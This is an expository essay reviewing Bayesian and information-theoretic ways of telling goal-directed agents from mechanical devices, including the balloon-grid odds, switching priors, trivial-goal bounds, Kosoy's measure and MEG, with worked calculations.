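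The 6.5 to 1 odds in favour of the agent model for a straight line should look suspicious, because going straight doesn't suggest a goal. The odds also grow with distance, reaching 438 to 1 after 100 straight steps towards a balloon, even though a ball rolling along the corridor would move the same way. The agent model wins because it has only one free parameter, its slip rate, whereas the device model has three in every context.

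We can remove this handicap by giving the device one slip rate for its whole table, like the agent's. Each entry in the table is equally likely to be any of the four moves, and the device follows the table except when it slips. The straight run then has a probability of ¼ × 1/11 = 1/44, the same as under the agent model. The path with a bend has a probability of 1/640 under the device model (ln 640 = 6.46 nats), and the odds for an agent are 14.5 to 1.

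A device model can also describe moves relative to the object's heading, as forward, back, left and right, so that "carry on if the way is clear" is a single rule for every direction. The following table gives the odds for an agent on the same two paths under different device models. In the half-count smoothing row, both the device and the agent learn by adding half an observation for each possibility, as Grünwald and Roos recommend, instead of the one observation added in the original formulas.

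| Device model | Ten straight steps | Ten steps with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| Original lookup table | 6.5 to 1 | 178 to 1 |
| Half-count smoothing | 2.8 to 1 | 79 to 1 |
| Moves relative to heading | 6.5 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| One slip rate for the whole table | 1 to 1 | 14.5 to 1 |
| Relative moves and one slip rate | 1 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |

The bend favours an agent in every row, by a factor of between 3.6 and 178. Most of the 178 comes from how poorly the original table generalises from one direction to another. The observer's list of devices therefore matters as much as the list of goals, and an observer who uses poor device models will infer agents too often.

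The two models in the original comparison also use different information. The agent model uses the object's position and a complete map of the maze, while the device model uses only the next cell and the last move. Such limited information may be a fair picture of a simple reactive machine, but it means that when the agent model wins, part of its advantage comes from using the object's position.

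### The paths on the balloon grid

Orseau and colleagues scored six paths in their simulator. All costs in the table are in nats, and lower is better.

| Path | Device | Agent | Favoured model and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 19.5 |
| Turning at every wall | 26.09 | 43.33 | Device, 17.2 |
| Fastest route to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 6.9 |
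| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 11.5 |
| Change of target, agent with one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, 27.7 |
| Change of target, agent that can switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 34.2 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 2.5 |

The object running in circles is the clearest example of a device. It repeatedly returns to the same few contexts and does the same thing in each, so the table soon predicts it well. No balloon explains the circles, so the agent model does worse than uniform guessing, which has a log loss of ln 4 = 1.39 nats per step, or 34.7 nats over the 25 steps.

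The wall-follower is easy to describe as an agent that "wants to avoid walls". Orseau and colleagues think it stops looking like an agent once you notice that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" covers the same behaviour. But their calculation didn't test the goal of avoiding walls, since all four goals were balloons, so the margin of 17 nats is evidence only against balloon-seeking. To compare the rule with wall avoidance, the observer would have to add that goal to the list, and the two might well score about equally, as with Dennett's thermostat.

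On the fastest route to the magenta balloon, the odds for an agent are about 940 to 1. This was the closest comparison, because the device model didn't do badly either. Most of the agent model's 11.31 nats must come from places where two directions were equally short, each of which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If every step had only one best move, a flawless path of T steps would total ln 4 + ln(T + 1) nats, and would need about 20,000 steps to reach 11.31. With ten such ties, a path of 19 steps would reach the same total, for example.

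The slow route shows how inefficient a path can be and still favor the agent model. The object took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. Each move on the grid takes the object one step closer to its target or one step further away, so if it never walked into a wall, it made 51 moves toward the balloon and 15 away from it. That is inefficient, but far better than chance. Orseau and colleagues attribute the result to how hard the blue balloon is to reach, which makes up for the detours. Uniform guessing would have a log loss of 91.5 nats on this path. The agent model's loss is 19 nats lower than that, and the device model's is 8 nats lower.

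For the random path, the posterior probability of a device is 0.92, but that number is misleading on its own because neither model predicts the path better than uniform guessing. Uniform guessing has a log loss of 138.6 nats over 100 steps, which is lower than either model's. This can be checked for the device model using the published counts of moves in each context, which cover eight contexts and 99 moves. Applying the multinomial formula to these counts gives 141.64 nats, exactly the published device score, while uniform guessing gives 137.2 nats on the same 99 moves. The device model fitted noise in each context, which raised its loss above that of uniform guessing.

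The agent model fits the random path best with a high slip rate, ε, of around 0.6. An object moving at random makes a wrong move three times in four when there is one best move, and half the time when there are two, so 0.6 is about what random movement should give. If we add a third model in which every move is equally likely, and give all three models equal prior probability, the third has a posterior probability of about 95 per cent. It is wise to include such a model from the start, because otherwise the calculation only compares the device and agent models, even when neither is useful.

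Most of these verdicts also can't be checked against a right answer. The experimenter moved the triangle along each chosen path, so its "real" nature was never in question. The results probably match what most people would say on seeing the paths, but Orseau and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgements to later work.

### Agents that change their goals

One path on the grid starts out apparently towards the blue balloon, but turns towards the green one before getting there. An agent model with one fixed goal fits this path badly, because half of the path looks like a series of mistakes whichever balloon was the goal. The comparison therefore favours the device model by almost 28 nats. But people often change their minds on the way somewhere, and we still consider them agents.

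The remedy is a switching prior, which comes from data compression. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) uses one to predict a sequence with a set of models when the best model might change partway. The method averages over sequences of models, with one model for each step, instead of over single models. With four goals and 60 steps there are 4⁶⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁶, too many to add up one at a time. But the prior depends only on whether the model changes from one step to the next, so the computer can keep one running weight for each model and update all the weights after each observation. The work grows in proportion to the number of models times the number of steps.

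In the version for the balloon grid, the agent keeps its goal after step t with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise redraws it from the four. Bayes' rule first raises the weights of the goals that made the last move likely. Each goal's new weight is then t/(t + 1) times this updated weight, plus 1/(t + 1) times the original ¼. No weight falls to zero, so a goal with a very low weight early on can recover within a few steps.

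Allowing the agent to change its goal lowers the probability of a path on which it never does. Over 60 steps, such an agent decides 59 times to keep its goal, with probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. These multiply to 1/60, which reduces the log probability by 4.1 nats. A single change at step t reduces it by about a further ln 4t, or 4.8 nats at step 30. If the new direction is instead treated as a run of slips, with a slip rate of 0.1, each wrong move reduces the log probability by ln 30 = 3.4 nats and each right move by 0.1. Two moves away from the old balloon are therefore enough to make a change of goal the more probable explanation.

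Veness and colleagues prove that, with N models, n steps and m changes, their version of the switching mixture needs at most (m + 1) × (log₂ N + log₂ n) more bits than the best sequence of models. The penalty for each change prevents the agent model from explaining an arbitrary path by switching to a new goal at every turn. It is also why Orseau and colleagues say that an object that switches goals counts as an agent only if the switches are rare.

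On the path with the change of target, allowing the agent model to switch goals reduces its negative log-likelihood from 92.1 to 30.3 nats. The odds change from about a trillion to one for a device to 700 trillion to one for an agent, although the path is the same. The first odds assumed that any agent would have a single fixed goal, so we should be cautious about reading them as the overall odds that the object was a device.

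The switching prior was introduced only for the one path that needed it, but this doesn't matter much. If the observer had given the fixed-goal agent and the switching agent equal weight from the beginning, the agent model's score would have worsened by at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats, and it would still have beaten the device model by more than 33 nats. A more serious objection is that the device wasn't allowed to switch too. A device that changed lookup tables halfway might have scored better than 64.5 nats, though it would have had to learn the second table as well as the first.

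The integral over ε doesn't combine well with switching, presumably because the number of good moves depends on which goal the agent had at each step. The switching version instead averages over 50 evenly spaced values of ε between 0 and 1. Orseau and colleagues warn that 50 values may be too coarse after a few hundred steps, since a long path can determine ε more precisely than the grid allows.

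Later work on tracking combines the same two ideas. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) allows a moving target to change its goal and re-estimates how strongly the target is heading toward its current goal as observations come in. It then simulates many possible futures, because there are too many possible sequences of goals for an exact forecast. It predicts where the target will go but doesn't test whether the target has a goal at all.

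### Replacing the four balloons with random rewards

The balloon grid works because someone chose four sensible goals by hand. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid the choice by drawing goals at random. They assign a random reward between −1 and 1 to every possible transition between states, and find the policy that is best for those rewards. Doing this over and over gives a probability distribution over policies, which takes the place of the agent mixture. The device mixture becomes a policy chosen completely at random. Their measure of goal-directedness for a policy π is the Bayes factor

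G(π) = P(π | best for random rewards) / P(π | chosen at random).

In a world with ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, so the denominator is 1/1,048,576. The numerator is much harder to compute, because it requires summing over all the reward functions for which π is best. Xu and Rivera avoid this sum by training a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a policy probability p of having come from a reward function, then by Bayes' rule G = p/(1 − p), so a policy with p = 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1.

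The experiment used 10,000 small random worlds with ten states, in which every action had a deterministic result and the system could always choose to stay where it was. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in place. Policies derived from rewards tended to keep moving and to pass through states with many exits, presumably because a system that settles in the first place it reaches will usually miss better rewards elsewhere. A simple logistic classifier did about as well as a small neural network.

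The method failed in worlds where actions had random results. The best policies for different rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so a classifier had little to detect. This is the same tie as in the ten-fork maze when all 1,024 exits could be goals.

A device model that chooses policies at random is also a very weak alternative to the agent model. It gives a simple rule such as "always turn right" the same tiny probability as any jumble of actions, so the comparison cannot favor simple devices such as the wall-follower. Xu and Rivera call the original device mixture more elegant than their own, and suggest a chain of baselines between random policies and policies that serve a few rewards.

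They also tried to extend the idea to language models. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on maths problems, with a training signal that covered every token, ten random tokens or just one. A classifier that read the model's internal activations could tell these versions apart, and it correctly ranked them by how many tokens the signal covered, even for models trained on a different set of problems. The link to goals is an analogy, in which a signal on few tokens stands for a reward in few states. The experiment doesn't test whether the sparsely trained models pursued any goal.

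### Programs in place of lookup tables

The opposite way to extend the comparison is to improve the devices. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that much everyday behaviour follows a script. For example, "wait for the green light, then go" is enough to predict what someone will do at a crossing, without working out where they are going. The paper's system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the observed actions, then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. The action that a program predicts has probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally, as in the device with a single slip rate. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the best programs and takes a weighted vote.

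Unlike the lookup table on the balloon grid, a program can count, store what happened twenty steps ago, or apply one rule in all four directions. Because it encodes a general rule, it can also make predictions in a place where nobody has yet observed the system. Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted character's behavior, then moved the character to a new map. They found that the same programs still predicted its next ten actions better than the rival methods did, though less accurately than on the original map.

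One of those rivals, AutoToM, is close to an agent model. It generates hypotheses about a character's beliefs and goals and works out what each would lead the character to do. ROTE predicted more accurately on a grid where characters move coloured blocks around, both for ten hand-written scripts and for ten people whom the researchers asked to act out the same scripts. It was also better at predicting which tool a language-model agent would use next while doing chores in a household simulator. ROTE was about as accurate overall at predicting the human players as 25 people who made the same predictions, but those people predicted better on some tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

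The comparison on the grid somewhat favoured programs, since every behaviour in it began as a program. The household results are stronger evidence for programs, because those agents were pursuing goals like tidying up toys. But Jha and colleagues found that restricting the programs to a strict list of states and transitions made predictions in the household setting significantly worse, and they suggest that models of planning may suit such cases better.

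These results don't give a Bayes factor between devices and agents, because the experiment measured how often each method predicted the right action. A Bayes factor would also need a clear line between the two classes, and some programs don't fall clearly on one side. Some of the hand-written scripts in the experiment, such as one for finding all the green blocks, use a standard search for the shortest route. Such a program contains a goal and derives its actions from it, so it is an agent model written in Python by the definitions used on the balloon grid.

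Using programs leaves one part of the original method unchanged, its account of mistakes. With a fixed ε, a slightly longer route and a walk in the wrong direction are equally likely errors, and the grid version also assumes that the agent knows the maze. An object that heads efficiently for the place where a balloon used to be would therefore look like a clumsy seeker of the other balloons. The general theory of Orseau and colleagues allows for an agent that is uncertain about its surroundings and learns about them, but their experiments don't use it. MEG, the measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), replaces the ε rule with a model of behaviour derived from the principle of maximum entropy, and can take its variables from any causal model.

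## Ruling out goals that would fit any behaviour

The agent model on the balloon grid had only four goals, so a behaviour that served none of them could fail the test. An observer who allows any goal loses this safeguard, because every behaviour perfectly fits the trivial goal of producing exactly that behaviour. The ten-fork maze gave all 1,024 exits equal weight as goals. Giving simpler goals more weight is the obvious remedy, and whether it works depends on how many bits it takes to describe a trivial goal.

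### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist studying a robot that somebody else built for an unknown purpose. The theorist knows the robot's whole policy, meaning how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, so watching the robot for longer won't help. The theorist wants to know whether this policy is the best way of achieving some goal.

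McGregor and colleagues couple the policy to a "teleo-environment", a world that takes in the system's actions and sends back sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system can't see. The goal is to maximise the probability that success happens at least once. The teleo-environment is the world the system supposedly believes it is in, which may be nothing like the real one, so it represents both beliefs and a goal. If the policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, the theorist may treat the system as having those beliefs and that goal.

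Every policy passes this test, because all policies are optimal in a teleo-environment where success is certain whatever the system does. A stricter test is whether some teleo-environment makes the policy the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues show that all deterministic policies pass this stricter test and no others do, and give the proofs in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

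Random policies fail because they are never the only best policy. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. If no policy can beat that average, each policy in the mixture must match it.

For any deterministic policy, including following walls or running in circles, one can construct a world in which departing from the policy ends any further chance of success. Suppose the world sends inputs at random, so that every situation can come up, and that success has a probability of ½ at each step as long as the system has followed the policy so far. A system that never departs from the policy will eventually succeed with probability 1. A system that departs at step 4 has had only three chances, so its probability of success is ⅞.

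McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for behavioural tests, and mention the test of Orseau and colleagues as one that has to overcome it. If every deterministic behaviour is optimal for some goal, an observer can't use that optimality to tell agents from other systems.

However, the theorem only establishes that a suitable goal exists, not that all goals are equally plausible. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to rank goals, and they doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by its belief that it must do exactly what it does. A Bayesian test ranks goals by their prior weights, so the theorem doesn't refute it, but the theorem does mean that only the prior can exclude trivial goals.

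In this framework, an observer who updates the beliefs attributed to a system has to assume that the system hasn't succeeded yet, even if it has. If a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after a few steps the rest of the policy is optimal for a version updated on that assumption. Suppose the first step leads with probability 0.9 to success and situation X, and otherwise to no success and situation Y, and the system can't tell which. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring the first success in Y. The best choice is B, although X is nine times as likely, because the system gains nothing from a second success. An observer who expected it to pursue a new success would wrongly count B as a mistake.

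### Why more data may not settle the question

Suppose we now let devices and agents be as general as possible, and give a description of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. For programs, this is Solomonoff's prior, which Orseau and colleagues consider the ideal choice for devices if computing time doesn't matter. Write ℓ(d) for the length of a device program d, and ℓ(u) for the length of an agent description u, which covers the goal and the believed environment. The two mixtures are

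M_d = Σ 2^(−ℓ(d)) × P(outputs | inputs, d)

M_g = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) × P(outputs | inputs, u).

Suppose that some program of *a* bits, an interpreter, can read any agent description and compute what that agent would do. The interpreter followed by u is a device of length a + ℓ(u) bits that behaves exactly like the agent. Since the device mixture contains all such programs, M_d is at least 2^(−a) × M_g. Orseau and colleagues make this half of the argument.

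The other half uses trivial goals. A prefix of *b* bits, meaning "the goal is to do what the following program does", turns any device into an agent description of b + ℓ(d) bits. *Goals and short descriptions* makes a similar point about machine learning, that any policy could be the result of training on a suitably constructed reward. So M_g is at least 2^(−b) × M_d, and putting the two halves together gives

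2^(−b) ≤ M_g / M_d ≤ 2^a.

Neither *a* nor *b* depends on the data, so the Bayes factor stays between these limits no matter how long the observer watches. The balloon grid had no such limit, so the odds for an object moving straight towards a balloon kept growing with distance. A universal device mixture contains a short program for "keep going", so it soon predicts each step almost perfectly and the odds level off.

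The limits may still be very wide. If the interpreter takes 200 bits and the trivial-goal prefix takes 10, the odds can reach 2²⁰⁰ to 1 for an agent and 1,024 to 1 against. But the upper limit reflects only the length of a planner, which counts towards the length of a device's program but not towards that of an agent model. In a programming language with a built-in planning command that takes five bits, no behaviour could favour an agent by more than 32 to 1.

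Observers with different priors usually come to agree as the data accumulate. Here they will come to agree about what the system does next, but may never agree about whether it is an agent.

The derivation needs several assumptions:

- Goals can refer to anything, including the system's own actions and its whole history.
- Each description marks where it ends, so that one program can contain another.
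- The devices are deterministic, or the agent model can copy their randomness.
- Agents that never slip have a fixed share of the prior. If the observer instead averages over all slip rates, as on the balloon grid, the lower limit slowly falls.
- Planning is computable, since otherwise there is no interpreter.

The last assumption fails for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment. But this makes less difference than it seems to. If some program of k bits predicts a system's outputs without error, M_d never falls below 2^(−k). Since M_g can't exceed 1, the odds for an agent can't exceed 2^k. Such a program presumably exists for a real machine, although k may be enormous.

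### Whether simplicity can separate a goal from a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach a similar conclusion about inferring what a person wants. They too assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy. They split it into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Without further assumptions, every reward function fits the observed policy, because some planner would produce that policy from it.

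The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. They describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs this policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else;
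- an anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with the negative of the same reward function.

The pair with zero reward is effectively a device model, and the greedy pair is an agent model with a trivial goal. Any pair that reproduces the policy can be used to compute it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy's shortest program. Each of the three degenerate pairs needs only a few bits more than that program, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be. This is essentially the same result as the bounded odds.

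They also show that for any planner and reward, the reversed planner with the negative reward is about equally complex. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites, and the call fits both. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help Alice, but a less serious one for agent detection. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves every prediction unchanged, so an observer who can't tell which pair is right may still be sure that Alice has a goal.

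Armstrong and Mindermann go on to argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, so choosing by simplicity favours the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much more irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. People's judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that the reasonable pair is more complex, and they call the claim a conjecture.

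I think this is the weakest step, and a comparison with physics brings out why.

We can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. A degenerate split puts the whole history into the "laws" and leaves the initial conditions blank, and by the same reasoning as before, it is about as short as any other. But the shortest program for the history presumably runs the real laws from the real starting point, so the real split should be about equally short. Similarly, if a person's brain contains something like a goal and a planner, the shortest program for the person's behaviour may contain them too. Specifying the sizes of the person's biases would then add no length to the description, since predicting the behaviour requires them anyway.

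This reply achieves only a tie with the degenerate pairs, and only if the system really works that way. That is easy to believe of a chess program but much harder to believe of a person.

Another approach is to fix the planner beforehand. Orseau and colleagues do this by assuming that an agent takes a best action except when it slips, which excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, one that observation alone can't supply. They don't object to such assumptions, and infer that people must share some, because people often agree about what others want. But fixing the planner means treating systematic biases as noise or as different goals. It also doesn't exclude the greedy pair, so trivial goals still have to be penalised.

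### Charging for computing time

One candidate is Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior, which favours programs that are fast as well as short. A simple version adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so doubling the running time increases the total by one bit. The penalty on a device that contains a planner then depends on its planning time as well as the length of the planner's code. The evidence for an agent can therefore grow with the difficulty of the planning, instead of stopping at *a* bits.

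Orseau and colleagues warn that if every device has an agent description, everything may start to look like an agent, because the agent model still carries no penalty for planning. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on goals, from 2^(−ℓ(u)) to 2^(−2ℓ(u)).

Three invented systems illustrate the effect. As before, the interpreter takes 200 bits and the trivial-goal prefix takes 10.

- The random table is a lookup table for the balloon grid, picked blindly from the 4²⁴ possible ones. It takes 48 bits to state and almost no time to run.
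- The slow calculation chooses its moves by the digits of some pointless sum. Its program has 50 bits and takes 2⁴⁰ steps.
- The planner has a goal of 30 bits that is quick to check, but planning for it takes 2⁴⁰ steps. A table of its moves would be far too long to compete.

The table below gives the length of the best device description minus that of the best agent description, so positive numbers favour an agent.

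| What the observer charges for | Random table | Slow calculation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10 | −10 | +200 |
| Length, and time for devices | −10 | +30 | +240 |
| The same, with the length of goals doubled | −68 | −30 | +210 |
| Length, time for devices, and time to evaluate the goal | −10 | −10 | +240 |

Penalising only devices for computation time makes the slow calculation look like an agent, by odds of about a billion to one. Doubling the penalty on goals corrects this, but not for much slower calculations. If the calculation took 2⁸⁰ steps instead, the device's penalty would be 130 bits and the trivial goal's 120, so the calculation would look like an agent again. Doubling also penalises genuine goals, especially detailed ones. Orseau and colleagues offer the doubling as an example and don't test it.

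The rule in the last row seems better targeted. It penalises a goal for the time needed to evaluate it, but not for planning time. To check whether a move is the one the slow calculation prescribes, you have to run that calculation, so the trivial goal loses its advantage.

Except for the doubling, none of these rules penalises a trivial goal much more than the device it copies. Armstrong and Mindermann explain why penalising running time can't do this. At worst, their greedy planner has to run the policy once for each available action. With four moves, that quadruples the running time, which adds two bits to the penalty. The planner can avoid even this if it can recognise a reward function that merely wraps a program, and run the program once. They also consider requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex, but an observer could get round that by using the indifferent planner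 in some situations and the trivial goal in the others.

### Restricting the goal or the agent

A more direct remedy is to restrict what goals can refer to. The balloon grid did this with its list of four goals, and MEG lets the observer choose a set of variables that the goal may depend on. If the goal can't refer to the system's own moves, "do precisely what was done" is no longer a possible goal. The trivial-goal half of the derivation then fails, and evidence against an agent's presence can accumulate without limit.

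How much this restriction excludes depends on the world. On an open grid, there are 252 shortest routes to a cell five steps up and five to the right, and a goal that depends only on reaching the cell can't favour one of them over the others. But in the ten-fork maze, every path has its own exit, so a goal about exits can pick out any path and the restriction achieves nothing. The restriction also makes an agent look like a device if its goal is about something else, as the wall-follower's may have been.

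McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer is bounded rationality, where a policy only has to be the best among those available to a system with limited memory or other resources. Suppose a driver has to leave a motorway at the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether they have passed the first. A driver who always leaves will take the wrong exit, and one who never leaves will miss both. Leaving with probability ½ at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. So a random policy can be uniquely optimal when memory is limited. But McGregor and colleagues show that in a problem of this kind, the observer can no longer attribute beliefs that update in the way described earlier.

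Limiting the available policies doesn't remove trivial goals, though. A policy that is the best of all policies is also the best of any smaller set that contains it. Limiting the beliefs a system can hold would probably help more. To have the trivial goal, a system would need to believe in a world that checks its every move against a complete copy of its own policy, and a system with little memory might be unable to store that belief.

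*Focus* has a related difficulty. It judges policies by whether a learning algorithm with limited resources could have produced them in pursuit of a goal. If the algorithm may use no resources, it can start from any policy and stop there, so every policy fits every goal. The essay therefore suggests requiring a minimum amount of learning, perhaps enough to update the value of every state once. Even then, a goal that every state satisfies fits all policies perfectly.

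### Asking how rarely a simple policy would do as well

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a goal. They look for the pair with the shortest total description. Kosoy looks for a goal that is much shorter than any policy that serves it equally well. One version of the measure is

g′(π) = the maximum over U and M of [log₂(1/p) − K(U, M)].

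Here U is a utility function, and M is a programming language that fixes the agent's prior beliefs by making environments that are simpler in that language more probable. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes both. p is the probability that a policy drawn at random, with shorter programs more likely, has an expected utility at least as high as that of π.

The full measure averages over environments, but a single known maze illustrates the idea. A policy that flips a coin at each of ten forks reaches the magenta balloon once in 1,024 attempts on average, so reaching it counts for 10 bits. Naming one of four balloons takes 2 bits, which leaves a score of 10 − 2 = 8 bits. But Kosoy's random policies are weighted towards short programs. If the route to the balloon is ten left turns, "always turn left" might come up one time in 16, and the score falls to 4 − 2 = 2 bits.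 Reaching a goal therefore scores low if a simple mechanism would often reach it by accident.

The trivial goal of behaving exactly as π does gets no credit either. Only π itself meets this goal as well as π does, so the first term is at most about K(π), the length of the shortest program for π. Describing the goal also takes about K(π) bits, so the difference is at most about zero.

Kosoy slightly prefers another version, g(π), which replaces log₂(1/p) with the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as π. Up to a constant, g is never smaller than g′, because any given k-bit policy has probability at least 2^(−k). For a computable policy, g is at most about K(π). Kosoy interprets g as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. If an object wiggles elaborately on its way to the balloon, its policy may need a long description, but the wiggle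 doesn't raise g because a simpler policy without it does just as well. Changing the programming language changes g by at most a constant.

The interpreter is a problem here too. In the comments on Kosoy's post, a reader objected that some very capable agents would get low scores, because a program that explicitly searches for the best action can be short. For example, the planner in the earlier table has a goal that takes 30 bits and a whole program that takes only 230, so it can't score more than 200 for that goal, however well it plans. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said she expects the version without computing limits to be only a toy model. A realistic version would penalize computation.

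If a program's complexity includes its running time as well as its length, a good chess player is complex however you build it, because it must either store good moves, which takes a long program, or search for them, which takes a long time. If running time is counted by its logarithm, a brute-force search through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about n bits, the same as storing an n-bit answer. Checkmate is easy to define and quick to check, so the player can be much more complex than its goal.

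A high score doesn't always identify the goal. Kosoy conjectured that for a perfect agent, the policy would determine the utility function up to local changes of scale. The conjecture is false as stated, because if the agent never takes some action, you can change the utility of what follows that action without changing the agent's behaviour.

The measure is also hard to use. It is uncomputable because evaluating a policy involves Solomonoff's prior, and switching to a prior that limits computing time usually still leaves the calculation intractable. The measure also applies only to a complete policy, so an observer who has seen twenty steps of the yellow triangle would first have to guess what the triangle would do in every other situation.

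## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices. It is related to Kosoy's measure, which nobody can compute, but it is rougher, and an ordinary laptop can compute it for small worlds. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines MEG on a causal model, a diagram that shows which variables directly affect which others and the probabilities of those effects.

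### From a goal to a prediction

The paper's running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation then takes four steps:

1. Choose a candidate decision variable and a target variable. Here the decision is the mouse's move, and the target is whether it gets the cheese. A utility function on the target stands for the goal, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
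2. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
3. From this set of policies, take the one that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Subtract the predictive score of uniform guessing.

The second step turns a goal into a prediction. Our mouse has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The prediction is the most random policy with that expected utility, which goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time on both sides. "Random" here means high in entropy, the average surprisal of a policy's own choices. By the principle of maximum entropy, an observer should choose the most random distribution that meets the known requirements, because it assumes as little else as possible. A mouse that always got the cheese when it was on the left and only 60 per cent of the time when it was on the right would also average 0.6. But wanting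 cheese is no reason to favour the left, so the prediction shouldn't include that bias.

The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG(π, U) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( log π*(d | x) − log(1/k) ) ].

Here π* ranges over the most random policies from step 2, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the option taken, x is the information the decision depends on, and k is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. For the mouse, the average log probability under the best π* is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Uniform guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats per decision. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of ln 2 = 0.69, the maximum for two options.

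After 24 trials, the 80-per-cent mouse is expected to provide 4.6 nats of evidence, or odds of about 100 to 1 over chance. The perfect mouse needs only seven trials to reach similar odds. Runs vary a good deal because each success adds 0.47 nats and each failure subtracts 0.92. Within one standard deviation, the odds after 24 trials range from about 7 to 1 to about 1,500 to 1.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

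For a single decision, the most random policies all have the same form:

π*(d) = exp(β × value of d) / Σ exp(β × value of d′),

where the sum runs over all the options d′. The rationality parameter β is 0 for an agent that chooses at random and infinite for one that always takes the best option. For our mouse, β = ln 2 gives the better move a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8.

This soft-optimal policy is a more sensible model of mistakes than the fixed slip rate on the balloon grid, because it makes worse mistakes less likely. Suppose three moves are worth 10, 9 and 0, and β is 0.5. The soft-optimal agent chooses them 62, 38 and 0.4 per cent of the time. An agent with a fixed slip rate would choose the second and third moves equally often.

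When there are several decisions in a row, the calculation works backwards from the last one. The value of an option d at step t is

Q_t(d) = E[ U_t + (1/β) log Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(d′)) ].

Ordinary planning uses the value of the best next option instead of the logarithmic term. The logarithm adds a bonus for flexibility, so two equally good options are worth (ln 2)/β more than one. An erratic agent is more likely to succeed by a route that leaves it several ways to reach its goal.

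The algorithm finds the right β by comparing the system's expected utility with that of the soft-optimal policy, raising β if the system does better and lowering it if the system does worse. The difference between the two utilities equals the slope of the predictive score, and the score has a single peak. Starting from β = 0 with a step size of 1, the first three estimates for the mouse are 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, converging to 0.69. For a perfect mouse, β would grow without bound, but the score would still converge.

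If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the algorithm can represent it with a neural network and adjust the network's parameters along with β. MEG is then the highest score that any utility function in the class achieves. The search may stop at a local maximum, so in practice it gives a lower bound on MEG. Both versions of the algorithm require running other policies in the system's environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour isn't enough.

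The choice of target can make a goal undetectable. Suppose a robot fetches the red ball when told "red" and the blue ball when told "blue", and hears each instruction half the time. Its MEG is zero if the target is only the colour of the ball, because no utility function over colour alone predicts the robot better than chance, but 0.69 if the target also includes the instruction.

### What follows from the definition

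Adding a constant to every utility leaves MEG unchanged. So does doubling every utility, because the best β adjusts. This matters because the numbers in a utility function have no natural unit. If β were fixed at 1, a perfect mouse's log loss would be 0.13 nats with utilities of +1 and −1, and 0.018 nats with +2 and −2, although the goal is the same.

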